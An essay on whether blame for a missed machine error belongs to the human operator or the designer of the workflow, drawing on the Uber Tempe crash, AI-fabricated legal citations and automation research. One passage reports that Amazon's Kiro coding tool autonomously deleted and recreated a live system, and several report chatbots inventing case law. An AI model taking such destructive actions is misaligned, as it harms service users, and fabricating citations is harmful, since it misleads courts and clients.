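# Who should bear blame when a human supervisor misses a machine's error: the operator or the design of the workflow

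## The question, its terms and the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

Many automated systems handle almost every case correctly, and the organisations that run them assign a person to catch the errors. A safety driver sits in a self-driving test car, a pilot monitors an autopilot, a radiologist reads scans that software has already marked, and a programmer reviews code that a machine wrote. Sooner or later the machine makes an error, the person misses it, and someone is harmed. Lawyers, philosophers and safety engineers disagree about whether the blame should then fall on the person whose job was to catch the error or on whoever arranged that job so that a miss was likely.

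The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is an unusually well-documented case. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car.

### The crash

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, a Volvo SUV hit Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car with its own experimental driving system, which was in control. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat with instructions to monitor the road and the system, and to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

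- 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead. The system classified her as a vehicle.
- Over the next four seconds the classification kept changing, between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each change discarded the record of where she had been, so the system kept predicting that she would stay put or move along the neighbouring lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not built it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk.
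- 1.2 seconds before impact, the system recognised that she was in the car's path and that avoiding her would take harder braking than its limits allowed. It then suppressed braking for one second and gave Vasquez no alert.
- 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.
- 0.02 seconds before impact, Vasquez began to steer away. The car was travelling at 39 mph.

Uber told investigators that it included the one-second pause because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If the hazard was still there after the pause, the system would brake hard only when that could prevent the collision, not just reduce the impact. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing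 commands. Without either kind of emergency braking, avoiding the crash depended on Vasquez. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its braking active and its sensors working ideally. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

Video from inside the car shows the operator looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. Streaming records show a television programme playing on her account for the whole trip. Uber prohibited operators from using phones at the wheel and could dismiss them for it.

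According to Newsday (2023), Vasquez's lawyers later said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. She had told the NTSB that she was attending to the tablet operators used to communicate with the system, but the tablet's log shows no such activity. Her eyes were off the road in all of these versions, but the differences matter for blame because reading a work message is a distraction that comes partly from the job.

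Until the autumn of 2017, months before the crash, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. Uber merged the two jobs to put more cars on the road, and gave the remaining person a tablet that made logging simpler. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a violation. Even so, in the eleven months to February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at recordings of her before the crash.

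### What the investigators found and what the prosecutors did

The NTSB voted 3-0 that the "probable cause" of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and doing too little to address their complacency, and it traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

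The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. One can accept every factual finding in the case and still disagree about who deserves the blame. News coverage tended to read the NTSB's probable-cause finding as a ranking of blame, with the operator at the top. Newsday, for instance, turned "probable cause" into "main cause". The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, spoke as though the organisation deserved more blame than the operator. Insurance Journal quoted him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first. In Smart Cities Dive (2019) he described the failures of both the driving system and the operator as "symptoms of a deeper problem".

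Vasquez faced a criminal charge, but Uber did not. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, passed the file to neighbouring Yavapai County because they had worked with Uber before. Yavapai's county attorney, Polk (2019), replied that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons, and sent the question of other charges back to Maricopa County. In September 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded not guilty, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The conviction is an "undesignated" felony, which a court may reduce to a misdemeanour if she completes the probation.

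At the sentencing hearing, according to Newsday, the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. The defence replied that a crash was bound to happen sooner or later once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

Companies still test cars in this way. In May 2026 the US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA (the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration), opened an investigation of the self-driving company Avride over a series of crashes in which an operator was supervising from the driver's seat. The investigation concerns the competence of the driving system. Avride's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), also attributes the defect to the system, which could carry out inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with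 high confidence". The contrast with Tempe is limited evidence, since NHTSA deals with defective vehicles and not the conduct of drivers, but it does show that the presence of a human supervisor does not always keep officials from focusing on the machine.

### Operator, workflow, missed error

Vasquez was the *operator*, the person assigned to watch an automated system or approve its outputs. The *workflow* consists of what the operator sees, how many cases arrive and how fast, and what tools, checks and authority to intervene the operator has. In Tempe it included having only one operator in the car, the tablet, the camera whose footage went unreviewed and the one-second delay before the alert. The *designer* is whoever sets the workflow. Tempe is simpler than many cases because Uber both built the driving system and employed the operator. A hospital that buys diagnostic software shares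 the designer's role with the vendor, because the vendor decides what appears on the screen and the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads a day.

A *missed error* is a machine error that the operator was supposed to catch but did not. In Tempe, the machine's error was failing to recognise a person walking into its path. The definition includes errors the operator may have been unable to catch, because much of the dispute is about whether the operator could have caught them.

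Researchers divide people's errors with automation into two kinds. In an *error of omission*, the operator fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. In an *error of commission*, the operator acts on a prompt that was wrong. Vasquez made an error of omission. The car gave no sign of trouble until it was too late, and she did nothing. A radiologist who orders a biopsy because software has flagged healthy tissue makes an error of commission. Errors are somewhat harder to classify in jobs that consist of approving outputs. A code reviewer who approves a faulty change has acted, but the mistake is essentially a failure to notice the fault.

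Two psychological tendencies help to explain such errors. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system that has so far proved reliable. They can occur separately. An operator may study a scan closely and still accept the software's assessment, which is bias without a lapse of attention. Complacency can occur even when there is no output to accept, as when an operator simply stops watching the road.

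Definitions of complacency in the literature differ in how much blame they imply. The NTSB cites one from a NASA report that refers to "self-satisfaction" and an "unjustified assumption" that all is well, which makes complacency sound like a vice. It also draws on later psychological work that treats complacency as insufficient attention, typically caused by the system's low failure rate, which makes it sound more like a side effect of reliable machines. The NTSB's own findings support both readings. It named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but it also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and wrote, of monitoring automation for failures, that "humans are very poor at this task". Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, also saw complacency in Uber's managers, who had decided they could do without the second person in the car because the tests had been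 going well.

### Four things "responsible" can mean

Some of the disagreement over cases like this one arises because people use "responsible" in different senses. Saying that Vasquez was responsible may mean that she caused the death, that she deserves blame for it, that watching the road was her duty, or that she must answer for it in law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated these senses in the 1960s, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his scheme to automated systems.

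*Causing the harm* is the broadest sense. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. It need not be the only cause or the most important one. The conditions at Tempe were a pedestrian in the lane, a car at about 44 mph, a driving system that held back from braking, Volvo's braking switched off, and an operator looking down, and together they sufficed for a fatal collision. Without the operator's inattention, or with Volvo's braking on, the remaining conditions would probably not have sufficed. Vasquez's inattention, Uber's engineering decisions and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did were therefore all causes, but this does not settle who is to blame.

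*Holding the duty* means having a task or obligation that comes with one's role. Vasquez had a duty to watch, and Uber had a duty to manage the risks of testing on public streets. People can neglect a duty without causing harm, as supervisors did when they left the camera recordings of thousands of safe trips unreviewed. Porter and colleagues add that the assignment of a duty can be defective. Whoever assigns a duty should state it clearly, fit it to the context, and make sure that it doesn't conflict with the person's other duties and that the person can fulfill it in practice with the support available. Their example of an unachievable duty is taking over an autonomous vehicle instantly. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, raises the same doubt about what Uber expected of Vasquez.

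*Deserving blame* for a harm generally requires having caused it. Philosophers usually also require some control over what happened and some knowledge, or a fair chance of knowledge, of what was at stake. An operator who misses an error that nobody in the same position could have seen is a cause of the harm and had a duty to prevent it, but does not deserve blame. Porter and colleagues argue that an automated system can cause harm and have tasks, but has no moral duties, because it cannot choose to act otherwise, and no legal duties, because no legal system recognises it as a person. If anyone deserves blame for the misclassification of Herzberg, it must therefore be a person or an institution.

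*Having to pay* is the part of legal liability that concerns compensation. A company can have to pay without being criminally punished, as Uber did when it paid the family and faced no charge. An employer may also have to pay for an employee's mistake without being at fault itself. It is less clear whether someone can have to pay without having helped cause the harm. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a necessary condition of legal liability, while *What's my role?* (2024), which builds on the same scheme, allows that someone can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution. The two positions are closer if putting the operator in the seat counts as a cause.

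"Vasquez was responsible for watching the road" and "Uber was responsible for the crash" can both be true, because they use "responsible" in different senses. The dispute is about blame and payment, and how far each should depend on who caused the harm or who held the duty.

### Abandoning the watch and missing something while watching

The hardest question is who to blame for an *honest miss*, in which the operator was looking and trying but did not catch the error. The Tempe crash is a poor test of this question because an operator who watches television on the job has *abandoned the watch*. If the NTSB's account is right, the Tempe operator knew the rule, could easily have kept it, and broke it for her own entertainment. Almost everyone thinks she deserves some blame, including people who think Uber deserves more.

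If the facts had been slightly different, even an attentive operator might have been unable to prevent the crash. The car was still coming out of a curve when its radar first detected Herzberg, and the NTSB accepted that an attentive driver might not have noticed her then. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. The NTSB estimated that the operator had 2 to 4 seconds to respond, and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have avoided the crash or at least reduced the impact.

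That is probably right, but the margin is thin for someone supervising a machine. An ordinary driver who sees a figure in the road brakes, but a supervising operator must also judge whether the car has detected the figure and is about to brake by itself. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the system misread an object, so the job required some waiting. If Vasquez had been watching the road throughout, had noticed Herzberg a second after the curve, and had given the car another second and a half to react, the car could well have hit Herzberg anyway.

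The police tested what could be seen from the driver's seat. An officer driving the same SUV along the same road at night, at 5 mph, spotted a similarly dressed colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but the purpose of the exercise was to see a pedestrian. The test establishes that Herzberg was visible, but it is weaker evidence that a person on a seventy-fourth lap, expecting nothing, would have noticed her in time. Polk seems to have seen the difficulty, because she recommended in her letter that experts analyze what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen" that night. Those are separate questions, since a driver can honestly miss something she should have seen.

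There is no sharp line between abandoning the watch and honestly missing something. Attention can fade gradually, and an operator who glances at a company tablet is doing what the company asked. It is also often hard for an outsider to tell which happened. The evidence in Tempe included video of the operator's face and a log from the streaming service, but when a reviewer approves faulty code, there may be no record of whether they read it carefully or only glanced at it. Even if the operator did abandon the watch, that does not automatically clear the designer, because a company that has already caught 18 people using their phones has reason to expect that others will.

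The honest miss is the harder case, and the one the positions below disagree about. Nobody broke a rule, so the operator's blame depends on whether a careful person would have caught the error, and the designer's depends on whether someone would have caught it under a different workflow.

### Four positions

1. The operator should bear the blame, because he or she accepted the task of catching errors, had the authority to intervene, and was the last person able to prevent the harm.

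2. The designers of the workflow should bear it, because they created conditions in which a miss was likely and had the power to change them, while the operator risks becoming what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system over which he or she had little control.

3. Blame should be divided between operator and designers in proportion to the control that each actually had.

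4. The organisation that runs the activity should pay for the harm whichever individual was at fault, so that compensation does not have to wait for an answer about blame.

These positions differ partly over values and partly over facts. The case against the operator is much stronger if careful people can reliably catch rare errors. If the threat of blame makes operators more vigilant, holding them to account protects pedestrians, but if only changes to the workflow reduce misses, it punishes operators without making anyone safer. Dividing blame by control assumes that jurors and the public can tell how much control each party had, and don't simply blame the person closest to the accident. The case for making the organisation pay depends in part on how existing law already spreads the cost, and on whether victims go uncompensated when no individual was clearly at fault.

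## The case for holding the operator responsible

People who hold the operator responsible argue that an organisation assigns someone to check a machine because the machine will sometimes be wrong, so the machine's error cannot excuse that person for missing it. Judges reason this way about lawyers who file briefs citing court decisions that a chatbot invented. Some companies reason similarly when they attribute a failure of their own AI tool to "user error".

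### Lawyers and invented citations

A chatbot asked for legal authority sometimes invents a case, complete with party names and a citation. This is a common form of hallucination. The lawyer who signs the filing is the operator, whose task is to catch these inventions. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, writes that the problem became widely known in 2023, when a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up.

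Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions on legal filings that contain AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of that year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to that point. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, he includes a case, with some exceptions, only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so the total leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. Hicks notes that most of the cases concern people representing themselves, so the total also overstates the number of professionals involved.

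The harshest well-known decision is *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. Butler Snow lawyers defending a suit over Alabama's prisons asked for permission to question a prisoner under oath. Matthew Reeves, a partner, took citations for the motion from ChatGPT and did not check them. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded Reeves, along with the colleague who drafted the motion and the head of their practice group, removed all three from the case and referred them to the state bar. She called Reeves's conduct "more than mere recklessness" because federal courts had repeatedly warned about invented citations and so had his own firm (Route Fifty, *Federal judge removes attorneys from Alabama DOC lawsuit after AI fabricated citations*, 2025).

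Manasco released the firm, Butler Snow, and two other lawyers without sanction. She wrote that the firm had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. The firm's precautions therefore counted in its favour and against Reeves, who had ignored them. She did sanction the head of the practice group, but he had signed the motion himself.

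The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) imposed a milder penalty in February, ordering a Dallas lawyer, Heather Hersh, to pay $2,500. She had used AI to write most or all of a brief, had failed to verify it, and had not been forthcoming when the court asked. Legal Newsline reported that she first denied using AI and then said she had used it only to tidy her prose, and that she might have avoided the sanction by admitting the truth. The order was addressed to her, not her firm. Other judges have imposed much harsher sanctions. One in New York ended the case and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed him, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

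English judges have said more about supervisors. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court dealt with two cases together. In one, a trainee barrister and a law centre had relied on five fake authorities. The judges decided against contempt proceedings. *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (New Law Journal, 2025) reports that they also told heads of barristers' chambers and partners in law firms to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure everyone understands their duties when using AI, and warned that courts would in future ask whether they had done so. Edge (2025), a barrister who appeared in the case, expects courts to be less forgiving of firms and chambers that give no guidance or training.

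All three courts began with the person who submitted the filing. When they considered the organisation, they looked only at the guidance it had given. A firm could provide adequate guidance and still assign its lawyers more work than they could check.

### Taking on the job

The operator agreed to watch for the machine's errors, usually for pay, and other people rely on that agreement. A passer-by who missed the same error would have wronged nobody, because it wasn't their job to notice it. A judge reads a brief on the assumption that someone has vouched for it. In US bankruptcy courts, a rule explicitly requires lawyers to certify that their filings are accurate. A judge applied it to a former lawyer at the large firm Gordon Rees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations*. The prosecutor in the Tempe case made the same argument when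 he said that the safety driver had one job.

The obvious objection is that accepting a task does not make it possible. Porter and colleagues make it a condition of properly assigning a duty that the duty be achievable. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, set a similar limit on the operator's fault. They regard it as negligent to follow a machine without consulting evidence that contradicts it, provided the evidence was accessible, meaning that a person with the right expertise, making the best mental effort, could have recognised the contradiction. Evidence that was on a screen but that workload or bad design had put out of practical reach does not count as accessible.

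Defenders of the position can accept this and still blame many operators. Someone who knows that the job cannot be done properly can report it, slow down or refuse, so carrying on in silence is a choice. On this view, the operator's fault lies in that earlier choice rather than in missing the error. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether people can be blamed for a later failure because of an earlier decision.

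### Blame for what one did not notice

Blame usually requires some awareness of what one is doing, and an operator who honestly misses an error is unaware of it. There are two common ways to justify blaming the operator anyway.

One argument for blaming the operator is that failing to notice something can itself be a fault. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) calls capacitarianism, people are to blame for what they failed to notice if they should have and could have noticed it. In an example from the philosopher George Sher, a mother leaves the dog in a hot car while she fetches her children from school. A dispute at the school holds her up for hours, and she forgets the dog, which she later finds unconscious. She wished the dog no harm, and leaving it for a few minutes was reasonable, but many people think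 she is to blame because she could have remembered it. This is close to the ordinary idea of negligence, a failure to meet a standard of care that one could have met.

The other is *tracing*, which looks for the fault in an earlier choice. People blame a very drunk driver because he chose to drink. It would be odd to blame him for steering badly, since he may be incapable of steering safely. Among operators, tracing applies to the safety driver who starts a night shift without having slept, and to the radiologist who agrees to read scans at a pace that leaves too little time to examine them. When she misses a tumour, she may be doing as well as anyone could at that pace, but she is at fault for having accepted it.

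Tracing blame back to an earlier choice leads to a regress. That choice must itself have been blameworthy, which raises the question of whether the radiologist knew she was doing wrong when she made it. If she did not, the blame must be traced to a still earlier choice. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen conclude that blame can only start with someone who knowingly does wrong, which would excuse most careless people. Murray, in *The Place of the Trace*, tries to stop the regress by separating two moments in the drunk driver's evening. In the bar, the man can still think about the drive home but does not. By the time he crashes, he no longer can. Murray thinks he can be directly to blame for the failure in the bar, and through it for the crash. If so, tracing depends on this direct blame, because it has to end at a moment when the person could have done better.

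Murray applies the same idea to attention, which is limited and which people divide according to how important and difficult they think each task is. A ship's captain on a familiar route starts daydreaming and hits submerged rocks. She never decided to daydream, so there seems to be no earlier choice to blame. Murray suggests that she may have been overconfident and so given the route too little attention from the start. An operator whose machine has been right for months is in much the same position, except that the captain knows ships can hit rocks, while the operator may have no idea what form the next fault will take.

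Another objection, from Manuel Vargas, is that people often could not have known where their earlier choice would lead. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, replies that the problem is much smaller once we look closely at what blame requires people to know. A radiologist who accepts an impossible quota cannot know which tumour she will miss, but she can know that she will miss some. Whether philosophers can blame her depends on whether they require foresight of the particular harm or think general foresight is enough.

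Lawyers who file invented citations are easy to blame on either account. Looking up a case takes minutes, and Hicks describes free tools that check citations against real court records. The lawyer also knows what to look for. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that fabrication is now a foreseeable engineering risk, so lawyers can no longer say they couldn't have imagined it.

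A safety driver or a code reviewer, by contrast, has no list of items to look up, and usually there is no fault to find. Neil Levy argues, against capacitarianism, that someone who would succeed only very rarely in similar situations does not really have the capacity to succeed. If attentive people in the same seat usually miss a certain kind of fault, this operator lacked the capacity to catch it, and neither kind of blame is justified. The citation cases cannot settle this, because Reeves did not check at all, so Manasco never had to decide what a careful check would have found. Even in law, looking up the citations would not reveal every error, such as the AI-written arguments Hicks mentions that quietly hurt the client.

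Tracing blame back to an earlier choice can also lead to someone other than the operator. If the operator's fault was accepting a pace too fast for checking, whoever set that pace made an even earlier choice, often with better information about the error rate. An operator who would have been dismissed for refusing also had less freedom to choose. Someone who blames the operator can reply that pressure reduces blame without removing it, as it does for a lorry driver who sets off exhausted because the dispatcher insisted. That seems right, but the example also supports blaming the dispatcher, and likewise whoever set the operator's pace.

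In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) also base responsibility on an earlier opportunity, in their case for people who oversee AI agents, programs that carry out long series of actions by themselves. Checking every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, so they place much of the overseer's duty before it starts work, when a person can set its rules and limits and decide when it must ask for help. They argue that anyone who had that opportunity must answer for the result, even if they did nothing wrong. Their example is a researcher who sets up an agent to handle her own mail. The argument fits her much better than it fits a reviewer who only approves the output of an agent whose rules someone else wrote.

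### The last person able to prevent the harm

The operator is the last person who can stop an error. Engineers and managers made their decisions months earlier, without knowing which case would go wrong, while the operator can see the case and has the authority to reject the machine's output. Operators do sometimes reject bad advice. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study in which pilots received an automated checklist instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. A quarter of the pilots did not comply. In a 2025 experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 estimates made with AI help, they gave up a correct judgment for wrong advice only 38 times.

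Neither result supports the argument as well as it first appears to. The other three quarters of the pilots shut down the wrong engine, compared with only a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist. It is hard to call an error a departure from reasonable care when most trained people make it, and here a change of checklist tripled the error rate. The pathologists did better, but the 560 estimates include those for which the advice was right, so the figures do not measure how often the pathologists followed wrong advice when they received it.

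An operator with the last chance to intervene may also lack control, because they have only a second to act or see too little of the machine's working to do more than guess. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. Their feelings do not prove that they were blameless, but knowledge and a causal link to the harm are usual conditions for blame.

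A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said that he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Being the last to handle the brief was enough for a finding against him, though the judge may have withheld a penalty because of his candour or because he had so little time.

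Companies use the last-chance argument to defend their products. Tesla blamed the driver when it defended the *Benavides* suit over a fatal Autopilot crash. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, responded similarly after the Financial Times reported that the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, had caused an outage in December 2025 by autonomously deleting and recreating a system. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes a spokesperson who attributed the event to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon published the statement on its news blog. It acknowledged only a limited disruption to one service in one region, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*.

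It is sensible to call the outage "user error" in that whoever gives a tool permission to delete a live system has made a mistake, whether the tool is an AI agent or a script. But permissions are part of the workflow, so it matters who set them. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that the AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval normally required for such changes. AWS introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems after the incident. Amazon's leadership had also set a target of 80 percent weekly use of the tool, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. "User error" is a fair description if an engineer carelessly widened the permissions, but if the engineer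 simply used a recommended tool with the access the company had given it, the error was Amazon's.

### Judgment and tools

Courts usually describe the lawyer's duty without reference to the technology. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit said in April 2026 that lawyers must verify what they submit, and that the duties behind this rule "apply no matter the tools attorneys use" (quoted in AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*). In *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), a district judge added that the standards for sanctions haven't changed either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions an American court rule that now explicitly requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. On this view, lawyers owe clients their own judgment, as doctors do patients, and neither can pass that obligation to software any more than to an unsupervised trainee.

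Jovchevski and colleagues give the argument a non-legal basis. They are most troubled by operators who follow the machine despite having seen evidence against its answer. In their example, a loan officer judges an applicant creditworthy but then accepts an AI system's high-risk label, although he knows the system was built on data with too few people like the applicant. He treats the machine's judgment as better than his own because it came from the machine. In their view, he has failed in a duty to use human judgment when the stakes are high, and the system's generally good record does not excuse him.

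Supporters of this view also concede an exception. Deferring to a machine can be rational when it reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task they cannot verify, and human intervention may then do harm. The argument is therefore weakest for the most capable machines. A radiologist who overrules better software to exercise her own judgment may serve her patients worse. Supporters can answer that the organisation should then stop presenting her as a check, and that she should form her own judgment as long as patients take her signature to mean she has done so.

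A more practical problem is that the tools lawyers might use to check AI output also make errors. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in legal research systems, even though these systems look up real documents before they answer. A lawyer who checks one AI product with another may wrongly believe that the work is verified. Lawyers can still meet their duty by reading the original court records, but a firm that buys such a system to save time is also encouraging them not to.

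### When nobody answers for the result

The last argument is that if reviewers never answer for what they approve, they can save time by approving everything and lose nothing. The machine's output may even protect them. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that software for predicting reoffending was reliable but preferred to use it anyway because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Holding reviewers responsible is meant to remove that protection.

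European law also tries to prevent empty review. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to override it, not just be present. But the Act applies this requirement to the system's design, which suggests that review can become a formality even when a reviewer is officially accountable. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss reports that Israeli analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target that an AI system had proposed. They describe the resulting killings as wrongful use of the system rather than a product of automation bias, because the analysts could not reasonably have verified the targets in that time. Blaming the analysts for each approval would not have given them more time. An organisation may even find it convenient to have a reviewer outside management who will take the blame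 when the review fails.

The citation cases do not show whether accountability makes people check more carefully. Manasco thought Reeves's lapse, after so many warnings, called for more than a fine and a reprimand, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025). The number of cases fell during 2026, but Charlotin told Robert that he largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

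Part of the argument holds even without the claim about deterrence. A judge who receives a false brief, or a family whose relative was misdiagnosed, needs someone to explain what was checked and why the check failed, and often only the reviewer knows. That is a good reason to make reviewers account for their work, and it is why Hersh's evasiveness counted against her. But a reviewer who gives an honest account of a careful check does not necessarily deserve punishment for the error that got through.

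## The case for holding the designers of the workflow responsible

A reviewer can check carefully and still miss an error. How often that happens depends partly on decisions the reviewer did not make, such as how many cases arrive in an hour and what the screen shows. People who hold the designer responsible argue in three steps:

1. The designer sets the machine's error rate, the pace of the work, the display and the time the operator has to react.

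2. These settings make some misses predictable. Nobody can say which operator will miss which error, but anyone who studies the arrangement can say that operators will miss some, whoever they are.

3. Whoever creates a predictable failure, and could change the conditions that produce it, is at fault when it happens.

The first step is nearly true by definition, because the designer is whoever sets the workflow. The dispute is over whether misses are predictable in this way and whether creating a predictable failure is enough to make someone blameworthy.

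### The tasks that automation leaves over

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who ends up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support in doing them. The operator's main tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Her point exposed a flaw in the attitude of many engineers who were automating power stations and chemical plants at the time and regarded the human operator as the unreliable part of the system.

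Taking over from a computer is hard because skills fade without practice. Where a practised operator would adjust a process in a few smooth moves, one who has spent months watching a computer do it tends to overcorrect, and then cannot tell whether a plant fault or their own corrections are making the output swing. Operators also need time to learn what state the plant is in. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for the process, whereas an operator who takes over in an emergency may have to act at once. The job then demands more skill than ordinary operation, because something has usually gone wrong.

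Bainbridge thought that people could not monitor machines effectively. Citing vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installed a computer to make decisions because human judgment was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for choosing which decisions to accept, and Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task".

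The half-hour limit applies much better to a safety driver or a control-room operator than to a code reviewer, who reads something new in every case. The point about judgment is more relevant to the code reviewer, at least once the machine writes better code than the reviewer does. These points count against the designer only if the designer had alternatives, and Bainbridge spends much of the paper on those. Designers can add alarms for rare events. They can build systems that fail obviously, because an automatic controller that compensates for a growing fault also hides it until it is beyond control. They can give operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice. If a failure unfolds within seconds, she wrote, the response has to be automatic, however much it costs. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable,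 nobody should build the plant.

Engineers have had this diagnosis since 1983, so a designer who now seats one person in front of a very reliable machine can hardly call the resulting inattention a surprise. The diagnosis did not come with a cure, though. Bainbridge herself rejected making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting it. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply her term to the discipline that developed to address such problems. Its main tools are training, procedures, design and more automation, and these can worsen the problems they are meant to reduce.

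### Errors that recur whoever is in the seat

The best-known terms for this argument come from the psychologist James Reason. His paper *Human error* (2000), written for doctors, distinguishes *active failures* from *latent conditions*. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the patient or the system. Latent conditions are weaknesses created by the earlier decisions of designers, builders, managers and the people who write procedures. Some, such as understaffing and time pressure, provoke errors at the workplace. Others, such as alarms that nobody trusts, leave a lasting gap in the defences. Reason pictures each defence as a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm occurs when the holes in many slices briefly line up, and active failures and latent conditions nearly always both contribute.

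Reason observes that the best people often make the worst mistakes, and that the same circumstances tend to provoke similar errors in different people. If so, misses may be predictable, and replacing the operator does not remove their cause. In the cockpit experiment with the engine-fire checklist, the checklist made the difference, not the choice of pilots. Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many one swats, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

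He also says that the exact form of an active failure is hard to foresee, but that managers can find and remedy a latent condition before anyone is hurt. This difference matters for blame because a designer has months to work on the workflow, an overview of many operators and perhaps records of near misses, while the operator may have only seconds to judge a single case.

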